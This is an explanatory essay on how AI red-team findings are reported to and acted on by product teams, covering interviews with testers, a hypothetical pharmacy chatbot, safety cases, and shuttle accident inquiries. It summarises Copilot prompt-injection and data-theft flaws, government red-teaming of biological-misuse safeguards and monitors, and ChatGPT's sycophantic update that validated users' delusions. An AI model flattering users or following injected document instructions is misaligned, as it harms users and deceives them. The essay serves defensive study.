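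It would be cheaper to have software compare each dose with the maximum on the label and send only suspicious answers to the pharmacist. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe answers, the pharmacist would have fewer than 20 to read per release, at a cost of under $100. The software would miss some unsafe answers, such as a normal dose for someone with kidney disease, so the pharmacist should also read a random sample of the answers it passes.

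Release tests also cover only the failures someone thought to include. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it put out an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

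## What red teamers and engineers say in interviews

Interviews get fuller answers than the trials with website owners did, but the answers come from small groups of people who agreed to talk. Most interviews about red teaming are also with people who find failures rather than the engineers who have to fix them.

### When testing comes last

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI systems or work closely with those who do. Five were red teamers at technology companies, two worked for firms that test systems for clients, and three were engineers who also tested systems. The others were five university researchers, a product manager and an outside risk expert. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

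Eleven interviewees described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing that began just before release. At that stage, a finding about the system's basic design can mean rebuilding part of it and missing the delivery date. One hired tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. (The blue team defends the system and often includes the developers who trained the model.)

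Another hired tester worked on weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door and paused sensors linked to the AI system. The testers also generated fake news of weather disasters. Managers at first thought they could use it to promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and told the team to stop. The testers turned off the monitoring features that their attacks relied on, but the defenders could not repair the flaw in the system's architecture.

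Testers often have little standing to object. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A junior tester who reports a flaw in the architecture is telling senior colleagues who are about to finish that they made an expensive mistake.

Some organisations avoid such arguments by narrowing the test. One interviewee's team of four checked a social media company's comment-writing bot against a list of keywords. Each member had a different part of the list, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. The expert on risk, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see if the bot would repeat any of them. With a list like this, nobody has to argue about whether a finding counts, but the test would miss the pharmacy's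 dosing failure, because an answer that gives an unsafe dose uses the same words as one that gives a safe dose.

The same expert's manager told testers not to bother with attacks that people had already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. The testers could have checked this by trying a few old prompts.

An interviewee at a shopping platform said her company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety but was content to be "the second least", because regulators were unlikely to single it out. She thought being the safest would make the experience worse for customers.

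These interviews show that such pressure exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Both accounts of pressure to let the defenders win came from the two testers at outside firms. Both testers mentioned weather information, so they may have been describing the same project. Ren and colleagues didn't interview the managers who called the attacks on the weather system unsustainable, and those managers may have had reasons the tester didn't know about. The keyword lists probably reflect Chinese rules on online content. A company elsewhere might narrow its testing differently, for example to the questions in a published benchmark.

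Late testing also happens outside China. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and on observation of three public red teaming events. They criticise such events for letting the public evaluate only systems that companies have already built. They also want red teams to examine the organisation behind a model, as red teams in other fields often do. At the pharmacy, this might mean asking why no pharmacist reviewed the assistant's answers before launch. The answer could be the most useful finding of the exercise, but no product engineer could fix the problem.

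Employees who raised ethical concerns about AI had already faced similar obstacles. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) identified three in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*: product launches took priority over ethics, companies that relied on metrics wanted numbers for things that are hard to count, and reorganisations broke up working relationships and caused knowledge of earlier decisions to be lost. Raising a concern therefore became personally risky, particularly for workers from marginalised groups.

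The pharmacy's testers would have an advantage in a company run by metrics because they could report their finding as a number, "3 of 400". A complaint that the assistant talks down to elderly customers would be harder to put on a dashboard. But the failure rate would still have to compete for attention with metrics that have targets, such as weekly users. If the company later reorganised, a signed risk acceptance would at least preserve a record of the earlier decision.

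### What recipients ask for

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people at AI companies what would make reports from ordinary users useful to them. They first interviewed seven practitioners and designed a reporting form based partly on the answers. Then 45 students used the form to write 164 reports about harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Ten practitioners, three of them from the first group, reviewed the results.

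All seven practitioners in the first round wanted to know what the user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom. They also wanted someone to check the reports before they had to rely on them, and thought it would help to know whether the reporter belonged to the affected group. In the second round, three practitioners also asked for a severity scale.

The form also includes a question about what the output would look like without the problem. Deng and colleagues didn't expect engineers to follow these suggestions, but the answers often show what the reporter objected to. The question would be useful at the pharmacy, where a tester who writes "the assistant gives the correct dose" has a different problem in mind from one who writes "the assistant tells the customer to ask a pharmacist", and the two fixes have different trade-offs.

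Several practitioners said they would prioritize reports that surprised other users. One compared this to learning in advance how people would react if someone posted the picture on Twitter. Surprise may be a reasonable guide to public embarrassment, but it would be a poor guide to harm at the pharmacy, because most customers can't tell that a dose is wrong and so might not be surprised by the most dangerous answers.

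When 84 online workers checked the students' reports, on average about 80 percent understood why the reporter considered the picture harmful. When many did not, it was usually because the report was unclear rather than because they disagreed about the harm. Deng and colleagues suspect that some reports were hard to follow because the form didn't ask where someone would use the picture. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most checkers did not, perhaps because few checkers belonged to the reporter's social group. A team that accepts only reports most checkers understand could therefore reject a real problem.

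Practitioners also use reports to persuade colleagues. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies. Five collected quotations from users partly to convince others on their teams that a problem was worth addressing. This mattered most to three people who had to rely on persuasion because their official jobs didn't include work on fairness. Another participant said that when a user flagged a recommendation as stereotypical, the team needed to know why before it could think of solutions.

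The pharmacy's testers have no customer to quote, since the failures happened in tests. They could ask a pharmacist to write two sentences about what would happen to a patient who followed the advice. That would explain the severity but not the likelihood, so the testers should put the failure count next to it.

It's unclear how far to trust these stated preferences. The practitioners who reviewed the students' reports didn't work on the product, so they had to imagine how they would use the reports, and nobody measured whether the reports led to fixes. These practitioners evaluated AI systems for a living, and the engineers who make the repairs may want something else, such as a test they can run. People also misjudge what helps them, as the risk matrix experiments found.

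### Why a product team might say no

Most accounts of why product engineers reject findings come from the people whose findings they rejected. The three engineers in Ren and colleagues' sample were also testers. Practitioners can be wary of interviews because taking part may mean admitting to flaws their company hasn't made public.

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who build products on models that somebody else trained, as the pharmacy's engineers presumably do. They then asked 86 other developers whether they agreed that certain things made AI safety difficult.

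| Difficulty | Developers who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is hard to see why a model behaves as it does | 87% |
| Good safety tests and benchmarks are lacking | 85% |
| There are too few people to do the work | 83% |
| Models are hard to monitor and update after release | 83% |
| Safety policies are hard to interpret | 79% |
| There is too little time and money | 74% |
| Safety measures make the product perform worse | 64% |

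One developer complained that no metric exists for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Without one, a team can't tell when it has finished, and every fix can lead to another report. Another developer had to follow a ban on "untrusted" software libraries that didn't specify which libraries it covered. Developers also had trouble reproducing safety problems, which made it harder to update systems to address them.

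The idea that safety measures make a product worse got the least support, and 14 percent of respondents disagreed with it. Still, interviewees described safety training that made a model less accurate and filters that slowed it down. An engineer in Ren and colleagues' study worked on a therapy chatbot that used standard questionnaires provided by psychologists. Long questionnaires made some users impatient or anxious, so the team shortened them. The shorter versions may be less accurate, but patients who give up halfway through a long one don't get assessed.

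The survey is weak evidence about why any particular failure stayed unfixed. Respondents rated difficulties that the researchers had drawn from the interviews, and it is easy to agree that time is short. Even a developer who ignored a report because it was embarrassing would probably agree. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least common practice in the survey, and about 13 percent of respondents never did it. Without that feedback, a team may never learn that it was wrong to dismiss a report.

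Engineers also have good reasons to suspect false alarms. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red teaming. Interviewees described attacks that worked once and then failed, and answers that began with a refusal but then gave harmful content. One warned that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model that agrees to explain how to build a bomb may give instructions that are entirely made up.

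Many of these practitioners had another model judge the answers because there were too many to read. But a judging model can give the same prompt different scores at different times. One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a well-known test collection, because he disagreed with their labels. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one noted that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

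These interviewees are an unusual group, since fifteen were PhD students and only 3 of the 16 people invited from industry took part. Company red teams may check their findings more carefully. But if only a model has judged the doses in a report, the pharmacy's engineers should ask for a pharmacist's opinion before spending $30,000. They should also ask who would realistically send such a question. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners often design tests without a particular group of users in mind, which gives engineers little information for estimating exposure.

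### Would clearer reports get more fixes?

People who design reporting forms usually assume that engineers leave some failures unfixed because they can't tell what happened, whom it could harm or how to reproduce it. If so, clearer reports should lead to more fixes. Practitioners' requests and developers' difficulties with reproducing problems support this assumption.

The opposing view is that incentives, timing and authority decide what gets fixed, so the report's format makes little difference. The managers of the weather software had seen the testers pause its sensors, and it is hard to imagine a clearer demonstration. They seem to have been furious because they understood what it implied, so a better report would probably have provoked the same reaction sooner.

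Authority can also work without much explanation. A developer whom Gao and colleagues interviewed consults the legal or compliance team about sensitive customer data and said that "if they say no, I just stop". An engineer in Ren and colleagues' study tested an app for trying on make-up and clothes, and its early results fell short of the standards for Apple's App Store. The company had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, but the director couldn't get the app into the store just by disagreeing with the red team.

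Deng and colleagues partly accept this objection to their work. They acknowledge that a reporting system leaves the decision to act with the company, where the pursuit of profit often hinders even people who care about the problem. They also suspect that practitioners who prioritize surprising reports do so more to protect the company's reputation than to protect the people affected.

Someone with authority still needs information to decide well. A manager who reads "3 of 400" may ignore it, while one who reads that a $30,000 fix could prevent $72,000 of harm a year may approve the fix. The practitioners who collected quotations evidently thought their colleagues could be persuaded, but the interviews don't show whether the quotations worked. Most of the Python developers acted on the warnings about weak encryption without being ordered to, though they could make the repair themselves in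 a few minutes.

A report also has to reach every developer whose models have the flaw. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Sinha and colleagues point out that Google later released models with the same weakness. Neither a better report format nor more authority inside OpenAI would have prevented that.

Both sides could be right about different findings. Suppose a red team reports 100 failures. Managers refuse to approve fixes for 40, however they are reported, because the repairs would delay a launch. Engineers can fix the other 60 without asking anyone, and they fix 40 of these when they get the usual reports and 50 when they get better ones. Better reports raise the overall fix rate from 40 to 50 percent, but no format could raise it above 60.

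Detecting that rise would take the 770 findings calculated earlier. Researchers could manage with fewer if someone recorded, before each report went out, whether the engineers could make the fix without permission. Among findings where they could, the fix rate rises from 67 to 83 percent, and detecting that takes only about 210 findings. The red team would have to produce about 350 findings in total to get 210 of these. To test how much authority matters, the researchers could send the same report either to the engineers alone or to both the engineers and the manager who can delay the release.

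A company can settle some questions of format and authority before testing starts. Sinha and colleagues recommend a practice from conventional security, where the red team and the organisation agree on the rules in advance, including what kind of report or demonstration the organisation needs to make repairs. The red team must then demonstrate each flaw and argue fairly for its importance, and the organisation must work with it on a remedy. The pharmacy could add a rule that any failure likely to cause more than 156 unsafe answers a month, the break-even point, goes to a named manager, who must either pay for the fix or sign a risk acceptance. Such a rule is easier to agree to before anyone knows which launch it will delay.

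The two teams shouldn't plan the attacks together, though. A university researcher in Ren and colleagues' study warned that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs in that process and become less creative. If the pharmacy's testers spend a day with the engineers, it should be after the 400 conversations.

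## Cases in which AI companies received warnings

A few public accounts record both a warning that reached an AI company and what the company did next. Unlike most interviews, they also describe the evidence the people in charge had when they decided how to respond.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in AI as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

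Before a release, experienced staff at OpenAI chat with the new model to see how it behaves, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The quantitative evidence favored launching the model. It generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of test questions. A small number of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against what it called the testers' "subjective flags" and decided to launch.

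Neither result was good evidence that the testers were wrong. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass them all. The A/B test could also favor a sycophantic model, because people often like a model that agrees with them. Suppose a manager thought there was a 20 percent chance that the update was too sycophantic. If a sound update has a 70 percent chance of doing well in the test and a sycophantic one has a 90 percent chance, then a good result should raise the manager's estimate to 24 percent.

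The training had a similar bias. Among other changes, the update rewarded the model partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this probably made it more agreeable. The company's A/B tests use the same ratings as one measure of success.

The New York Times gave a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In the investigation, which Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the new version felt off. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating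 user delusions*, the team found the model too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway to prioritize engagement.

The difference between these accounts matters to anyone who writes reports. A clearer warning might have changed the decision if the testers said only that the model felt off, but it probably would have made little difference if they called the model sycophantic and managers overruled them. Both accounts may be partly right, since different testers may have said different things. OpenAI has a reason to describe the warning as vague, and employees looking back on a public embarrassment have a reason to remember it as clear.

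OpenAI's testers could have made a stronger case with perhaps a day's work. They could have written 50 messages in which a user proposes something foolish, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, sent each one to the old and new versions of the model, and counted the approving replies. If the old version had approved 5 of the plans and the new one 20, chance would have been a very unlikely explanation, and managers would have had a number to weigh against the A/B test results. The testers could also have cited OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

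Instead, the release served as the test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if the new version gave harmful encouragement to only 1 in 10,000 of them, it would affect 50,000 people a week. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because the previous version behaved better. The pharmacy would have that option only if an earlier version of its assistant gave safer doses.

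### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is proxy measurements or "qualitative signals" and A/B results look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI's later system cards, which describe a model's safety testing, contain some evidence of better measurement. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists "minimizing sycophancy" among the model's advances. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from later in 2025, introduces sets of tests, including one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In April, the company had been researching emotional reliance but hadn't made it part of the release process.

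System cards are much less useful for checking the promise to block launches. A company publishes a card when it releases a model, so a model that testers had blocked wouldn't normally have one. To check it, outsiders would need a list of the testers' objections and the decisions that followed, including decisions to delay.

The addendum also describes a repair to harmful content, for which OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, respond with care and point people towards real-world support. The company reports that replies falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 percent less common. This figure measures how often the failure occurs, not how many tickets were closed. A repair that worked as well for the pharmacy would cut its 375 unsafe answers a month to between 75 and 131.

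But the percentage doesn't show how many bad replies remain, and because it measures the whole effort, it's unclear how much the experts contributed. The safety evaluations in the addendum also use language models as graders. Such graders can work well when the rule is clear, but one that misreads distress the same way ChatGPT does would miss some failures.

### Reports about Microsoft Copilot

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four security findings about Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection*, they let a user see the assistant's hidden instructions, upload file types it is supposed to refuse, and run commands inside the isolated environment where it works. Microsoft dismissed the reports because the findings didn't qualify as vulnerabilities.

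Microsoft's reasons were that the behaviour crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised access to data or extra privileges. Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude refuses the same inputs, so Microsoft could block them too.

This is a good answer to the experts who considered such behaviour an unavoidable limitation of language models, but it doesn't answer Microsoft's point that the behaviour did no damage, since a fix can be possible without being worth making. OWASP's position, as TecnetOne summarises it, also partly supports Microsoft's. OWASP doesn't regard exposing an assistant's hidden instructions as a vulnerability in itself, but it does see a risk if they contain sensitive data or if the company relies on them to enforce security. Microsoft would have found it much harder to close a report that demonstrated either of these.

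Microsoft explained its decision, so Russell could dispute it. But Microsoft's reasons would also rule out the pharmacy's wrong dose, because that error affects only the customer's own session.

Microsoft says it typically pays no bounty for a report, even a correct one, if the company is already investigating broad mitigations for that kind of flaw. This saves it from paying repeatedly for something it knows about, but may also give researchers less reason to report new variants.

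In August 2025, researchers at the security firm Varonis told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot called Reprompt. In their demonstration, an attack that began when the victim clicked one link stole data including the victim's name, location and details of events from their Copilot chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). The theft continued even if the victim closed the chat. Windows Central (2026) reported that Microsoft had patched the flaw by January 13, 2026. There was no evidence that criminals had used it, according to Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

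Russell also had a working demonstration, at least for the file restrictions, but it didn't show harm to anyone else. The two reports differed in findings as well as presentation, so comparing them can't show that a better presentation would have changed the outcome of Russell's. The comparison does fit Microsoft's stated rules. A tester writing to a team with similar rules should state any harm to another person in the first line.

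Reprompt still took months to fix, and two later flaws in Copilot lasted at least as long. One was CoSnitch, which Varonis reported in December 2025 and Microsoft patched on August 18, 2026, according to a page from United Nations University. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that it put victims' emails, stored files and calendars at risk. Constantin (2026) describes the other flaw in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*. A researcher showed that a malicious document could make Copilot quietly alter a report and pass the problem on to the next document.

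| Finding | Demonstrated effect | Microsoft's response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's four reports | A user gets around Copilot's limits | Closed as not vulnerabilities | |
| Reprompt | Theft of personal details | Patched | 135–165 days |
| CoSnitch | Exposure of emails, files and calendar | Patched | 230–260 days |
| "Word worm" | Altered reports, spreading to other documents | Two fixes, neither complete | Still working after 144 days |

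(The table gives ranges for two of the flaws because only the month of the report is public.)

Google's Project Zero, which gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, would have published the details of Reprompt and CoSnitch long before the patches arrived. The delays may mean that flaws in AI assistants are hard to repair, that Microsoft gave these a low priority, or both. The Word flaw also shows that counting patches can be misleading, since Microsoft issued two and someone had to retry the attack to discover that it still worked.

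Researchers who report such flaws also have to overcome distrust. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls a report from Zenity Labs "sobering". Zenity built a replica of an AI agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Microsoft's tools, and showed that an outsider could get customer data out of it. The realistic replica seems to have persuaded a reader who might not have been persuaded by a general warning. It is weaker evidence about McKinsey's own agent, which may have safeguards that the replica lacked.

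### Joint testing with government institutes

The fastest repair in these cases followed a report from testers already working with the company. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws. In some circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access during that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

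CAISI first thought that OpenAI's security measures made the flaws useless to attackers. If the testers had stopped there, they would have had a weakness with no known consequence, much like Russell's. They kept working and developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

This may be partly because an engineer can check such a report quickly. If attempts succeed half the time, five of them have a 97 percent chance of reproducing the problem at least once, compared with 4 percent for the pharmacy's failure. The flaws were also partly in conventional software, which is usually easier to fix.

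From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI to try to get past the safeguards that keep ChatGPT from helping with biological weapons and other biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and its internal policy on what counts as misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for violations. OpenAI switched off some protections, including account bans, so that the testers could examine the others separately.

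The two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training for classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. OpenAI doesn't say how many led to no change.

The institute tested again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, a step missing from most accounts of fixes. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack, one that works on many different requests, took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which in normal use would probably get the attacker banned.

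OpenAI acted on these findings, although an engineer could have dismissed them as unrealistic. Real attackers can't read the monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI bans their accounts, so the attacks would surely succeed less often in real use than in the tests. OpenAI presumably considered biological misuse so harmful that even unlikely failures were worth fixing, and it had set up the exercise to find weaknesses.

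Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to get dangerous help from Claude. Anthropic gave both organizations early versions of the classifiers, details of their design, a record of known weaknesses and its specific content rules. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which helped them refine their attacks. During critical phases, the teams were in touch every day.

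Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the institutes found. In response to one universal attack, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking one example. This is more work, but a narrow patch might have left Anthropic in the same position as Microsoft with the Word flaw. Anthropic doesn't report how long any of the repairs took.

The company believes its documentation let testers focus on promising areas rather than "searching blindly", but a university researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues feared that testers who know how a model was built become less creative. Neither view is based on a comparison of testers with and without inside knowledge. The pharmacy could try both approaches by giving some testers only the customers' chat window and showing the rest the assistant's instructions and filters.

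Unlike Russell, the institutes dealt with companies that wanted them to test their products, shared their rules beforehand and had technical staff ready to act on the results. There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most, but sharing the rules is the easiest to copy.

### What published cases leave out

OpenAI wrote that, "looking back", its testers' comments on GPT-4o were "hinting at something important". The importance of those comments was much harder to recognize before the launch. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year, and testers may have had similar feelings about some updates that caused no trouble.

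To see how much this matters, suppose a company considers 100 updates, 5 of which are seriously bad:

| | Testers uneasy | Testers not uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad updates | 4 | 1 |
| Good updates | 19 | 76 |

If the company launches all 100 despite the testers' warnings, four of the 23 they warned about will end in public trouble. Journalists may write about each of those four, but nobody will write about the other 19. The testers were right 17 percent of the time, but a reader of the news could easily conclude that uneasy testers are always right.

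The company could still be wrong to ignore the testers. Four of the 23 updates that worried them were bad, compared with only 1 of the 77 that didn't, so their unease is informative. Blocking all 23 would avoid four bad launches, which is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than about six times as much harm as blocking an update (23 ÷ 4 = 5.75). For a chatbot with 500 million users, a bad launch could easily be that much worse. It would be better still to spend a day or two testing each of the 23 and block only those that do badly.

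Warnings that lead to good decisions can go unnoticed, just as false alarms can. If the testers' doubts had stopped the GPT-4o update, the public would probably never have heard about it. The same bias affects how people remember older disasters, such as the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Russell's reports are an exception because they became public without any known harm, but only because Russell published them. Others whose reports Microsoft closed may have accepted the decision and said nothing.

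Companies also write much of the record themselves. The report of a one-day repair at OpenAI comes from OpenAI, which gives no repair times for the dozen or more reports from the UK institute. The UK institute confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies gave it in-depth access, including to non-public tools. NIST (2025), the US agency that includes CAISI, mentions "concrete security improvements" at both companies. But both statements refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. The arrangements are voluntary, so an institute that publicly criticised a company might lose its access.

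Security firms have the opposite incentive, because a dramatic flaw is good publicity for them. But their claims are often easier to check than a company's account of its own decisions, since others can try the attack.

A company can learn more from its own warnings than outsiders can, if it writes each one down before deciding what to do. Each entry needs a prediction specific enough to check, such as "the new version will approve more foolish plans than the old one", and a rough probability, along with the decision and the reason for it. Some months later, someone can score every prediction, including the forgotten ones. Measuring the testers' true success rate precisely would take a long time, because 4 correct warnings out of 23 give a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 39 percent. Blocked updates are harder to score because no customer ever uses them, but the team can still test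 them on the 50 foolish plans.

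## Safety cases and what accident inquiries found

OpenAI was going to launch its GPT-4o update unless someone gave managers a strong enough reason to stop, and a feeling that the model was slightly off wasn't enough. In some industries, the people who want to go ahead must first argue that it is safe. Before a company can run a nuclear power station or an offshore oil platform in Britain, for example, it must explain in writing why the installation is safe. Engineers call this a safety case, or an assurance case if it also covers other properties, such as security.

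An assurance case justifies a claim about a system using evidence about its design, development and behaviour in tests, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report for NASA. A safety case has to explain why the evidence makes the system safe enough. Guidelines and standards essentially specify only which evidence to produce, so a company can run every required test without giving that explanation.

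### A safety case for the pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy's team would start with the claim it wants to make and divide that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The assistant is safe enough to answer customers' questions about medicines for the next year | Claims 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2. It gives fewer than 156 unsafe dosing answers a month | 400 test conversations |
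| 3. It gives no doses for the few drugs where a mistake is most likely to be fatal | Tests of a filter for those drugs |
| 4. If it starts to fail more often, staff will notice and switch it off | A pharmacist's weekly check of a sample of answers |

The argument is that the assistant does little harm if its unsafe answers are rare, almost never fatal and soon noticed. The limit in claim 2 is the break-even point for the $30,000 fix.

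A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Safety engineers distinguish three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. The three unsafe answers rebut claim 2, since a failure rate of 0.75 percent would mean about 375 unsafe answers a month.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. If only a language model graded the 400 conversations, it may have missed some unsafe answers.
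- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if correct, doesn't support the claim. The 400 conversations may be unlike the ones customers have.

Claim 1 depends on claim 2, so the team can't release the assistant on this argument. It could fix the assistant and retest it, or stop it from answering dosing questions. It could also argue that few customers ask the kind of question that caused the failures. If 3 of 300 past conversations in the logs included such a question, customers would have at most about 1,450 such conversations a month. Even at the top of the interval for the failure rate, those would produce only about 32 unsafe answers.

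This would deal with the tricky conversations but leave the other 48,550 a month, which nobody has tested. To keep total failures below 156, the team has to show that fewer than 124 of those conversations, about 0.26 percent, go wrong. By the rule of three, that means testing nearly 1,200 ordinary conversations without finding a failure. A bug ticket about three bad answers would probably never have led anyone to test the ordinary questions.

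A safety case also moves the burden of proof away from the person who reported the failure. An engineer handling a ticket can get 20 safe answers and close it without changing the product, and customers keep using it. In the safety case, the same 20 answers barely change the evidence for claim 2, which would then be three failures in 420 conversations. Unlike a ticket, a defeater stops the assistant from shipping if everyone ignores it.

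A tester could abuse this by holding up a release with trivial doubts, so somebody has to decide which doubts count. The team could abuse it by writing claims so vague that no finding is likely to defeat them, such as "the assistant is generally reliable", so it is better to agree on the claims and their limits before testing begins. A manager can still sign a risk acceptance and release the assistant with claim 2 defeated, and the case will then show that the manager released it without that claim.

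### The Challenger charts

The argument over the space shuttle Challenger is partly about whether the engineers explained a danger badly and partly about who had the burden of proof. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous launch. The forecast for the morning was 26 to 29°F. The company's managers passed this advice to NASA, which asked them to reconsider, and the managers then overruled their engineers. A joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

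In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers' charts. None of the 13 charts related ring damage to temperature. They left out 92 percent of the temperature data, including the launches without damage, which are needed to see whether cold makes a difference. They also drew attention to two launches on which hot gas had leaked past a ring, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F, so temperature looked irrelevant. Tufte plotted damage against temperature for the earlier flights and argued that nobody who saw the result would have dared to launch.

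The engineers' defenders, including Roger Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch, reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn Tufte's plot. They knew the ring temperature for only two launches. Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received nothing. The defenders also think Tufte plotted the wrong things. His damage score combined erosion, heating and leaks, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. He also mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, which differed by 11 degrees on the coldest earlier launch.

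The defenders have a personal interest, at least in Boisjoly's case, but the point about missing data is a strong one. It doesn't fully excuse the charts. The engineers could have put what they did know into a table like this one:

| Ring temperature | Laboratory test | Earlier launch |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | Ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds | Light gray soot around 30–40 degrees of a joint |
| 50–53°F | Ring lost contact for over 10 minutes | Black soot around 80 degrees of one joint and 110 of another |
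| 26–29°F (forecast) | Not tested | Never flown |

Darker soot meant more gas had leaked. Some evidence was against a link between cold and leaks, since the seals had held when the company fired full-size boosters on the ground with the rings at 47 to 50°F. Two launches are also weak evidence of a trend, as the defenders accept.

The last row would have mattered most if those who wanted to launch had been required to show that the seals would work at 29°F. They would have had no test or flight to cite, and the boosters' certification didn't go below 40°F. The engineers could have pointed this out without a plot. But NASA had known about the problem with the seals since at least August 1985 and had decided to keep flying while engineers worked on a new design. The engineers had lost the argument for stopping all flights, so they had to defend a particular temperature. In the defenders' view,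 NASA then wanted evidence that Challenger was not ready, though people who took part in the call still disagree about whether the burden of proof shifted.

### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing. An engineer at NASA's photo lab reported the strike the next day, according to Spaceflight Now, but managers declined to request pictures of the wing in orbit. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

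While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers used earlier tests to estimate the damage and presented their results on slides. The heading of one slide suggested that the test data were "conservative", meaning that the estimates erred on the side of safety. Near the bottom, in the lowest level of bullet points, the engineers noted that the tests had used pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit Columbia was about 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large.

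The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) drew on an analysis by Tufte to criticise the slide. The board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that it was about a danger to the crew's lives. It also criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers, because explanations and supporting details disappear as information moves up an organisation.

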